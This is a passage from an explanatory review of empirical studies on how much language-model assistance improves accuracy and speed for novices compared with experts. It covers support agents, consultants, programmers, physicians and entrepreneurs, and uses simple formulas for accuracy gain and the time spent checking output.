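Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In one version, participants recruited online followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Across the experiments, the people who best resisted persuasion scored high on need for cognition, which measures how much someone enjoys thinking hard, not how much they know about the subject.

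Expertise can provide the feedback that these students lacked. A microbiologist who already knows the answer to a microbiology question can tell at once whether the chatbot got it right. On a legal question, the same person gets no such feedback and may keep the high trust that most people seem to start with, which would look like amnesia even if they remembered every error the chatbot had made in microbiology.

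Experts can be right to trust a chatbot more on unfamiliar subjects than on their own. They may ask difficult questions about their own field and basic ones about others, and models generally make fewer errors on well-documented basics. A microbiologist who has caught a wrong incubation time can still reasonably believe the chatbot's explanation of what a contract is. The risk comes if the microbiologist then asks about an obscure clause in that contract, because the answer will be worded just as confidently and the microbiologist will have no way to tell that the question has gone beyond the basics.

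## How much a user gains over working alone

How much a person gains from a chatbot depends on how well they would have done alone, as well as on how many of its errors they catch. A physician who already knows all the answers gains no accuracy even by spotting every error, but a novice who misses them all can still gain a great deal if the chatbot is usually right.

### A simple model of the gain

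Take a question with one right answer. Someone working alone gets it right with probability b, and the model gets it right with probability m. When the person uses the model, they accept its answer unless they notice that it is wrong. They notice a wrong answer with probability d, the detection rate, and then give the answer they would have given alone. If they never reject a right answer, and their errors are independent of the model's, then

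accuracy with the model = m + (1 − m)db

The first term covers the times when the model is right. The second covers the times when the model is wrong, the person notices, and the person's own answer is right. The gain is this accuracy minus b. The table shows four cases with invented numbers.

| Case | Right alone (b) | Model right (m) | Errors caught (d) | Accuracy with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
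| Novice, easy question | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Expert, easy question | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Expert, deep question, weaker model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Expert, deep question, stronger model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

On the easy question, the novice gains 61 percentage points and the expert only 3, though the expert still ends up more accurate. The model is equally reliable for both, but the expert is already right 95% of the time and so can gain at most 5 points. The model still roughly halves the expert's error rate, from 5% to 2.4%.

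On the deep question, the expert gains 8 points from a model that is wrong half the time, compared with 3 points on the easy question, where the model is wrong a tenth of the time. A higher error rate on deep questions therefore doesn't have to make a model less useful to experts, because experts make more errors there too. If the model gets 90% of the deep questions right, the gain rises to 26 points.

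A model can also make people less accurate. The gain is negative when

m < b(1 − d) / (1 − db)

For the expert in the table, this threshold is 0.79 on the easy question and 0.32 on the deep one. A model that was right 75% of the time on both would slightly lower the expert's accuracy on the easy question and raise it by 19 points on the deep one.

If m and d stay the same, the gain always shrinks as b rises. But d usually rises with knowledge too, and when the model is often wrong, the higher d can let experts gain more than novices.

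An abstention works like an error that the user always notices. If the weaker model declined every deep question it would have got wrong, the expert's accuracy would rise from 78% to 85%. A novice who knew 5% of the answers and caught a tenth of the errors would improve only from 50% to 53%, but would know which questions were still unanswered.

### Two doubtful assumptions

Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians who used the CORA system allows a rough check of the formula's assumptions. Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong. The same questions tended to be hard for both, so the errors weren't independent. When physicians rejected a wrong answer, their own answers were less likely to be right than their answers were overall.

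The physicians also rejected some of CORA's correct answers. If they had accepted all of them and had still handled its wrong answers the same way, their accuracy would have been 91.7% instead of 82.6%, a gain over working alone of about 21 percentage points instead of 12. Both departures from the assumptions make real gains smaller than the formula's estimate.

### Customer support agents

The best-known workplace evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. Over a few months in 2020 and 2021, the company gave many of them a tool built on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The tool suggested replies during chats and linked to technical documents, and the agents could ignore it.

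With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe small gains in speed and small declines in quality among the most experienced and most skilled agents. They first reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers, and people still often quote those figures.

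The results by experience look similar. With the tool, agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no change. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents who never had it needed eight to ten months.

These results fit the simple model, because the tool's developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. Newcomers were therefore getting the advice of much better agents, while the best agents were getting something close to their own. The tool also made agents' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, where most of them worked, so some of the gain may have had little to do with product knowledge.

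Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared common problems with rare ones, which is closer to the question of depth. The tool cut chat length by about 10% for the two most common topics, which made up half of all chats, by about 14% for moderately rare topics, and by 11% for the rarest tenth. Even new agents knew how to handle the most common problems. The tool presumably had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from, and it made no suggestion when it had too little training data.

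The same agent could also gain more from the tool on less familiar questions, as long as the model had been trained on enough examples of them. Among topics that were equally common overall, the tool saved about 15% of the time on those an agent had handled least and 10% on those the agent had handled most. These figures measure speed, not whether the answers were right, and a rare payroll problem is much better documented than an incubation time in a single paper.

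The agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it crashed, those who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The estimates are noisy because crashes were rare. If the effect is real, comparing people's work with and without the model on the same day would understate the benefit, because their work without it had also improved.

### Regression to the mean

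Because of regression to the mean, sorting people by past performance can make a tool seem to help the weakest most, even when it helps everyone equally. Suppose all workers are equally good and average 5 points, but luck moves each month's score up or down. Without the tool, those who scored 4 last month and those who scored 6 will both average 5 this month. With a tool that adds one point to everyone's score, both groups will average 6, so the first group will seem to have gained two points and the second none.

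Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced the influence of luck by averaging each agent's skill score over three months. They also checked for regression to the mean, which alone should have lowered the output of the most skilled third. Output rose in all three skill groups after the tool arrived, though regression could still have exaggerated the differences between them.

The results by experience are more convincing on this point, because a lucky month doesn't change how long an agent has been in the job. The researchers also adjusted for the normal improvement of new agents. Managers decided when most agents got the tool, so the timing wasn't random, but a pilot that gave the tool to about 25 randomly chosen agents had similar results.

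### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of similar work. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a tool based on its Qwen models to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 customer service agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The tool suggested what a customer's problem was and what to do about it.

On average, agents with the tool identified problems 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The tool had no measurable effect on how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. This suggests that the tool didn't improve the solutions agents gave, perhaps because company rules limited what they could offer.

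Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle. It had no clear effect in the fourth, and ratings in the top fifth fell by 0.28.

This looks like an even stronger version of the earlier result, but regression to the mean could account for part of it. Agents with unusually low ratings one month tend to have higher ones the next, and those with unusually high ratings tend to have lower ones. A control group solves this only if the analysis compares low-rated agents who got the tool with low-rated agents who didn't. The main regression equations that Ni and colleagues print allow for changes over time that affect all agents alike, but not for separate changes in each fifth. If they analysed the fifths in the same way, some of the regression to the mean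 would show up as an effect of the tool.

The size of the estimates adds to this suspicion. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the tool to always using it would raise ratings by 2.1 points in the lowest fifth and lower them by 1.5 points in the top fifth. Those are very large changes on a five-point scale for a tool that drafts suggestions at the start of a chat.

Other evidence suggests that the tool did disrupt the best agents. They were handling several chats at once, and those who used the tool spent more time away from each customer and replied more slowly in the later stages. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes. Regression in customer ratings wouldn't directly produce these changes, though some of the estimates are only weakly significant. The best agents used the tool in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth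 of agents, so blind trust in it probably wasn't the cause.

The most skilled people in these two studies were good customer service agents, some with only a few months' experience. A specialist with a decade in a field may differ from a novice in ways that neither study could measure.

### Writing tasks and the ceiling effect

Noy and Zhang dealt with regression to the mean more cleanly in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on the second task. Other professionals graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

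In the control group, the grades on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41. Because of regression to the mean, someone who scored one standard deviation below average on the first task would be expected to score only about 0.41 standard deviations below average on the second, even without help. In the group with ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. The difference between the groups was largest among people who had scored low on the first task, so ChatGPT did help them more, and their improvement was not just regression to the mean.

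On average, ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low first grades improved by one to two points, while those with high first grades kept their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

The ceiling effect could explain why the best writers' grades didn't rise. Someone who already gets 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale has little room to score higher, so a real gain may not show up in their grade.

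The quality of ChatGPT's writing also set a limit. A third of the people in the ChatGPT group submitted its first output unedited, and most of the others changed little. Their grades were no higher on average than those of raw ChatGPT output. In the simple model's terms, they accepted nearly everything, so everyone ended close to m and gained about m − b. Raising this limit would have required a better language model, not a different scale.

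Noy and Zhang chose tasks that required clear, fairly generic writing, but not specialised knowledge of a company or precise factual accuracy. Their results are good evidence that weaker writers gained more in quality from GPT-3.5, but little evidence about its value to someone who needs a correct incubation time. Strong writers saved time, which also counts as marginal usefulness if checking the output doesn't use up the time saved.

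### Consultants and a misleading business case

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants on tasks that GPT-4 could do well and on one chosen because GPT-4 would probably fail it. The consultants worked at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of applicants. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

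About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The average quality score was 4.4 out of 10 for consultants without GPT-4, 5.7 for those with it, and 5.9 for those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it.

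The gains usually quoted are 43% for consultants who had scored below average on a first task and 17% for those who had scored above. These figures compare each group's score using GPT-4 with its own earlier score, so they include regression to the mean, which may well have been large. Across the whole experiment, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, after adjusting for access to GPT-4 and some personal characteristics. GPT-4 may also have narrowed the differences between consultants, but the gap between 43% and 17% is at best a rough guide to who gained more. The overall benefit is much better established because it was measured against a control group.

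The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from staff interviews changed how they should read it. Without GPT-4, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used it and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompts.

Under the simple model, if GPT-4 was always wrong on this case, these results imply that 84% of consultants with GPT-4 alone, and 71% of those with the introduction, either noticed the error or relied on their own analysis. If it was sometimes right, the shares must have been lower. Either way, the consultants were accurate enough on their own that accepting even a modest share of wrong answers lowered their accuracy.

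The consultants who used GPT-4 also wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations, even when they chose the wrong brand. That would have made the mistake harder for a client to spot.

A current model might well solve this case, since GPT-4 was more than three years old by late 2026. The result shows that a model can worsen skilled people's performance at their own kind of work, but the share of tasks on which this happens will have changed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also chose this task because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the result doesn't measure how often consultants would meet such tasks.

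### Biology questions and laboratory work

Two trials published in 2026 tested how much models from about mid-2025 helped people with little biology experience. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

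A ratio like this can describe very different gains. Going from 5% to about 21% correct is a fourfold improvement, and so is going from 20% to about 83%. An expert who already got half the questions right could at most double their score. Such ratios favour people who start with low scores, so they aren't enough on their own to compare novices with experts.

Novices with models did better than experts without them on three of the four sets of tasks for which the researchers had experts' scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A model can therefore make up for a large difference in knowledge on written questions, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have helped the experts less. Experts with models might have done better than either group.

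The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the computing tasks. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have helped them use the models well.

The second trial tested practical work rather than written answers, and found much less benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference is one person and could easily be chance.

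So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit, a problem known as a floor effect. The researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one. People with models also tended to get further through the work, even if they didn't finish.

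Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on prior experience in biology. They could examine this for only one task, and nearly all the participants were novices, so the result doesn't extend to experts.

The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between the participants may have contributed, but the nature of the work probably mattered more. A written test requires only a correct answer, while laboratory work also requires the skill to carry out the instructions. A gain in accuracy on written questions is therefore a poor measure of how much a model helps with practical work.

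### When the model does better alone

The formula implies that a person using a model should be at least as accurate as the model alone, because it assumes the person accepts all the model's right answers and corrects some of its wrong ones. But in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The gap was much wider in an earlier medical experiment.

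Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. The control group could use any source.

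When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models were worse at choosing what to do, getting 56.3% of cases right, and people using them got less than 44.2% right.

In the formula, m must be the accuracy of the answers people receive, not the model's accuracy when given a complete description. People in the experiment often left out details the model needed, and they didn't always use its correct suggestions. A benchmark score can greatly overstate the gain for such users, even if the model has all the necessary knowledge.

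This could make novices gain less than the invented numbers in the table suggest. A physician would know which symptoms to mention and could recognise the right condition in a list of five, so m would in effect differ between a physician and a layperson asking the same chatbot such questions. But the physician would probably also have identified the condition without help, so a better conversation wouldn't necessarily mean a larger gain. Bean and colleagues tested only members of the public, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

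## What checking costs an experienced user

Gains in accuracy don't show whether a model saves time. An expert who could do a task correctly without help benefits only if prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes take less time than doing the work.

### A break-even calculation

Take a task that an expert can do alone in 60 minutes. Let a be the minutes spent prompting and waiting, v the minutes spent checking, r the minutes needed to repair a bad result, and p the chance that the result is usable as it stands. If the expert always checks and never misses an error, then

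average time with the model = a + v + (1 − p)r

The model saves time if this total is under 60 minutes. When a bad result means starting again, r is 60, and the model saves time only if p is above (a + v)/60. The numbers in the table are invented, and every row includes 10 minutes for prompting and waiting.

| Case | Checking | Repair | Break-even chance of a usable result | Average time if 80% are usable |
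|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check, start again | 5 min | 60 min | 25% | 27 min |
| Slow check, start again | 30 min | 60 min | 67% | 52 min |
| Slow check, partial repair | 30 min | 30 min | 33% | 46 min |
| Check nearly as long as the task | 50 min | 60 min | 100% | 72 min |

A model that fails most of the time can still be worth trying if its answers are quick to check. In the last row, even a perfect model saves the user no time.

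The break-even point depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work, and that ratio could rise or fall as someone gains expertise. Someone who needs three hours for the same task, and could also check the result in 30 minutes, would break even at 22% instead of 67%, because there is more time to save. But a novice probably can't check that fast. If the novice needs 90 minutes to check and the expert needs 5, the novice breaks even at 56% and the expert at 25%.

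### A trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers through their own professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

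Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 of them with AI allowed, and reported their own working time. Defining the tasks beforehand matters because developers using AI can produce more lines or changes without getting more work done.

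In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to zero, so the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

Everyone had expected a large speed-up. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who knew the design predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could estimate time fairly well in general but misjudged AI's effect. This is also a problem for the everyday argument, which relies heavily on experts' own impressions of whether chatbots help them.

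### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. They warn that the trial was too small to test the causes separately.

Familiarity is the factor closest to the claim that chatbots help less the more someone knows. For about half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how experienced they were with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks where they needed to look up little. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very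 specialised part of a project, saw no way for an agent to do better there. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether they gain more than experts, but it suggests the same person gains less on more familiar work. In the break-even formula, familiarity shortens the time a task takes without AI, while prompting and waiting may take as long as before.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions in Cursor. If they wrote the code by hand after each rejection and used accepted suggestions unchanged, then by the break-even rule, prompting, waiting and checking would have to take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand to save time. But all the developers sometimes modified the AI's code, and 56% often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line it wrote.

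Checking explains only part of the slowdown. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and about 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 71 minutes, that is about 6 minutes of checking and 3 of waiting. Without the checking, the task would still have taken about 65 minutes, compared with 60 without AI. Developers also spent time writing prompts and making attempts they later abandoned; one lost at least an hour to abandoned attempts on a single problem. The 9% may leave out some checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately.

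The models also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer said they knew to keep a particular line because of an odd case involving older data, but found this very hard to explain to the model. Specialists in almost any field have such knowledge, and putting it into a prompt takes extra work.

The developers could have avoided losing time by working without AI. Becker and colleagues suggest that they kept using it because they believed it was helping. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which could be a good reason to accept slower work. Lack of practice with Cursor is less likely to explain the slowdown, since developers who had used it before were slowed by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

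### The follow-up that became hard to run

These results are for tools from early 2025. The researchers' organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the original trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task would take |
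|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 min |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 min |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 min |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, though both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with working without AI.

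Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. If users can do other work while they wait, most of the waiting time no longer counts in the break-even calculation, and a slow agent can still save them time.

METR thinks the estimates probably understate the real speed-up, because the missing tasks are those where developers expected AI to help most. This reasoning depends on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. But someone who expects to save 18 hours would have to be very wrong to gain nothing, so METR is probably right that the estimates are too low.

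The effect of the missing tasks is less clear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up and did not offer 20% as a best guess. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

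Surveys give far higher figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents also thought, in retrospect, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The respondents were different people doing different work, but the comparison is a good reason to discount the survey.

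None of this measures the time colleagues spend reviewing the result. The first trial counted the author's time, including changes made after a review, but not the reviewer's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than output. These figures don't show a net loss, because a large percentage increase from a low base can still matter less than a modest gain in output. They do suggest that when a developer saves time, someone else sometimes has to do the checking.

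### Physicians who left out right answers

Trials have also found that physicians using a model can score lower than the model does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases with a carefully developed prompt.

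The time spent checking GPT-4's answers doesn't explain this result well. Physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, so there is no sign that it slowed them down. Neither residents, who are still in training, nor attending physicians, who have finished it, gained significantly. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test either explanation.

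In a companion trial, physicians did take longer when they used GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do next in cases that often had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, but spent about two minutes more per case than the 11 or 12 minutes the others took. In this trial, physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%. The scoring gave credit for good suggestions but did not deduct points for bad ones, so longer answers may have had an advantage.

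How physicians work with a model also matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The 75% came from the initial answers of the group that saw the model second, so part of that group's gain may have come from reviewing the case again. Years of experience made no significant difference.

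Having the physician diagnose first also made the model's opinion less independent. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% when the model did. An expert who states a view before asking the model for a second opinion may therefore get much of that view repeated back.

The most direct evidence that physicians leave out good advice comes from a randomised trial from April 2026, a later addition to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 101 attending physicians, all generalists, wrote plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores modestly, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. In the chats, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians didn't include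 in their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers in those chats.

Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more didn't predict a better score. Some of the omissions may have been reasonable. Wu and colleagues scored the plans for completeness, and their grading software was strict about steps that a plan implied but didn't state. A busy physician might also skip a recommendation because there is no time to check it, but the trial didn't test whether this explained the unused advice.

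### Results by seniority

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, is one of several recent medical studies that compared physicians at different levels. With a model's help, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, perhaps because they were already close to the maximum.

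Harder cases leave senior physicians more room to improve. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The two gains did not differ significantly. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists at every level of experience also improved.

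In other studies, juniors caught up. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found significant differences between levels of seniority before physicians saw a model's suggestions and none afterwards. But it tested only seven physicians at each level on five cases, so it could easily have missed a remaining gap. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, trainees looking at brain tumours included the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5% of the time without a model's help and 81.1% with it. Fully qualified radiologists did so 80.7% of the time without help.

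Familiarity with the case may matter as much as seniority. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans and then revised them after seeing AI recommendations. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary primary care cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. On the specialist cases, the share of guideline recommendations they followed rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. Like the developers, the physicians got more from AI on work they knew less well. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because there were so few physicians and the scores penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests.

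Most of these studies measured accuracy on written cases and left out the work a physician has to do to explain an unusual recommendation to a patient or arrange an extra test.

### Ten hours for ten answers

Checking is especially slow when an answer depends on research papers. To test the automatic grader for their *HALLUHARD* benchmark, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check just over 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. It took them around 10 hours, because they had to understand the cited papers before judging whether the papers supported the claims.

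If each student spent 10 hours, checking took about an hour per answer, or five minutes per claim. If the 10 hours were their combined time, it took half that. The students also had to pick out the claims, which an ordinary reader wouldn't do. Still, a full check would use up all the time the model saved if a microbiologist could write a similar summary in an hour, though it would be well worth doing if the summary would have taken a day.

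A specialist who has already read the papers could check much faster. Checking may take them the least effort in the middle of their field and far more just outside it, where they know enough to ask a detailed question but haven't read the sources.

Software can do some of the checking. Running Fan and colleagues' grader on the same ten answers cost about 11 cents for web searches, plus the cost of running the language model. Its verdicts differed from the students' on about 12% of claims, compared with 18% for an older method that uses only search extracts. With about 12 claims per answer, that means one or two doubtful verdicts in each answer. The grader can therefore help an expert decide what to check first, but it can't replace the expert on a claim that matters.

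### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Checking takes the least effort when a machine can do it. Programmers can run automatic tests in seconds or minutes, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof. The person then has to make sure that the tests cover what matters, or that the formal statement means what they intended, which can still be real work. Becker and colleagues reported early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change correctly without help. But it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so passing the existing tests wouldn't have made those changes ready to use.

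Quoted passages also save time. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians saw the cited text with relevant sentences highlighted and were allotted under two minutes per question to answer alone, judge the sources and reconsider. But they often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Highlighting makes it easy to confirm that a source contains certain words, but deciding whether those words establish the claim can require reading the rest of the paper.

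The microbiologist can check the incubation time quickly if the chatbot quotes the sentence from the 1974 paper and links to a readable copy. Without a source, the microbiologist has to find the paper, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. If no paper gives the number, the only way to check it may be to grow the cultures, which takes days.

The more reliable a model is, the longer it takes to find each error. If checking a result takes 30 minutes and 80% of results are right, an expert finds one error per 150 minutes of checking on average. If 98% are right, finding one takes an average of 25 hours. It then makes sense to skip the check for a draft that someone else will review, but not for a drug dose. Checking everything uses up some of the time a better model could save, but experts who stop checking will miss the errors that remain.

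Omissions are even harder to check, because there is no statement to look up. Wu and colleagues tested medical advice from AI systems and found that missing recommendations made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician could verify every line of an AI system's plan and still not notice that it lacked an essential test. They would need to know what a complete plan contains, which is most of the work of writing one. A specialist who sees such cases every week may already know this, but a generalist would probably have to work through the case from the beginning.

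## When experts gain more than novices

A specialist who knows what a complete plan contains can check a model's plan faster than a novice and make better use of its suggestions. Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If expertise and chatbots are complements, experts should gain more from a chatbot than novices. Many of the trials that found larger gains for novices gave everyone the same well-defined task, which left experts little opportunity to benefit more.

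### Choosing which advice to follow

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied a much less well-defined task, running a small business. They recruited 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms. A random group could send unlimited WhatsApp messages to an adviser built on GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. The median participant was 26 years old and had run the business for a year.

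Overall, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue or profit. The researchers had also planned in advance to look separately at businesses that had been doing worse or better than the median.

| Earlier performance | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −10% |
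| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the interval for the benefit just includes zero. But the two effects differ by 0.27 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.48). Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this gap, because each effect is the difference between businesses that had the adviser and similar ones that didn't.

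The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner chose which to try. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, which would have contradicted the premise that experts ask the deeper questions. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. It reports that neither the questions nor the advice seemed to account for the result, and attributes it to which suggestions the owners followed.

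A made-up example shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose the adviser offers four suggestions: one would raise profits by 20%, one would lower them by 20%, and two would have no effect. An owner who always recognises the best suggestion gains 20%, and one who picks at random gains nothing on average. An owner who chooses the harmful one half the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other three, loses about 7% on average.

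Better judgement may explain the result, but owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money or staff to carry out good advice. Few people with a year's experience are experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, in this randomised trial, the people who were already doing better seem to have gained more.

### Students with more experience

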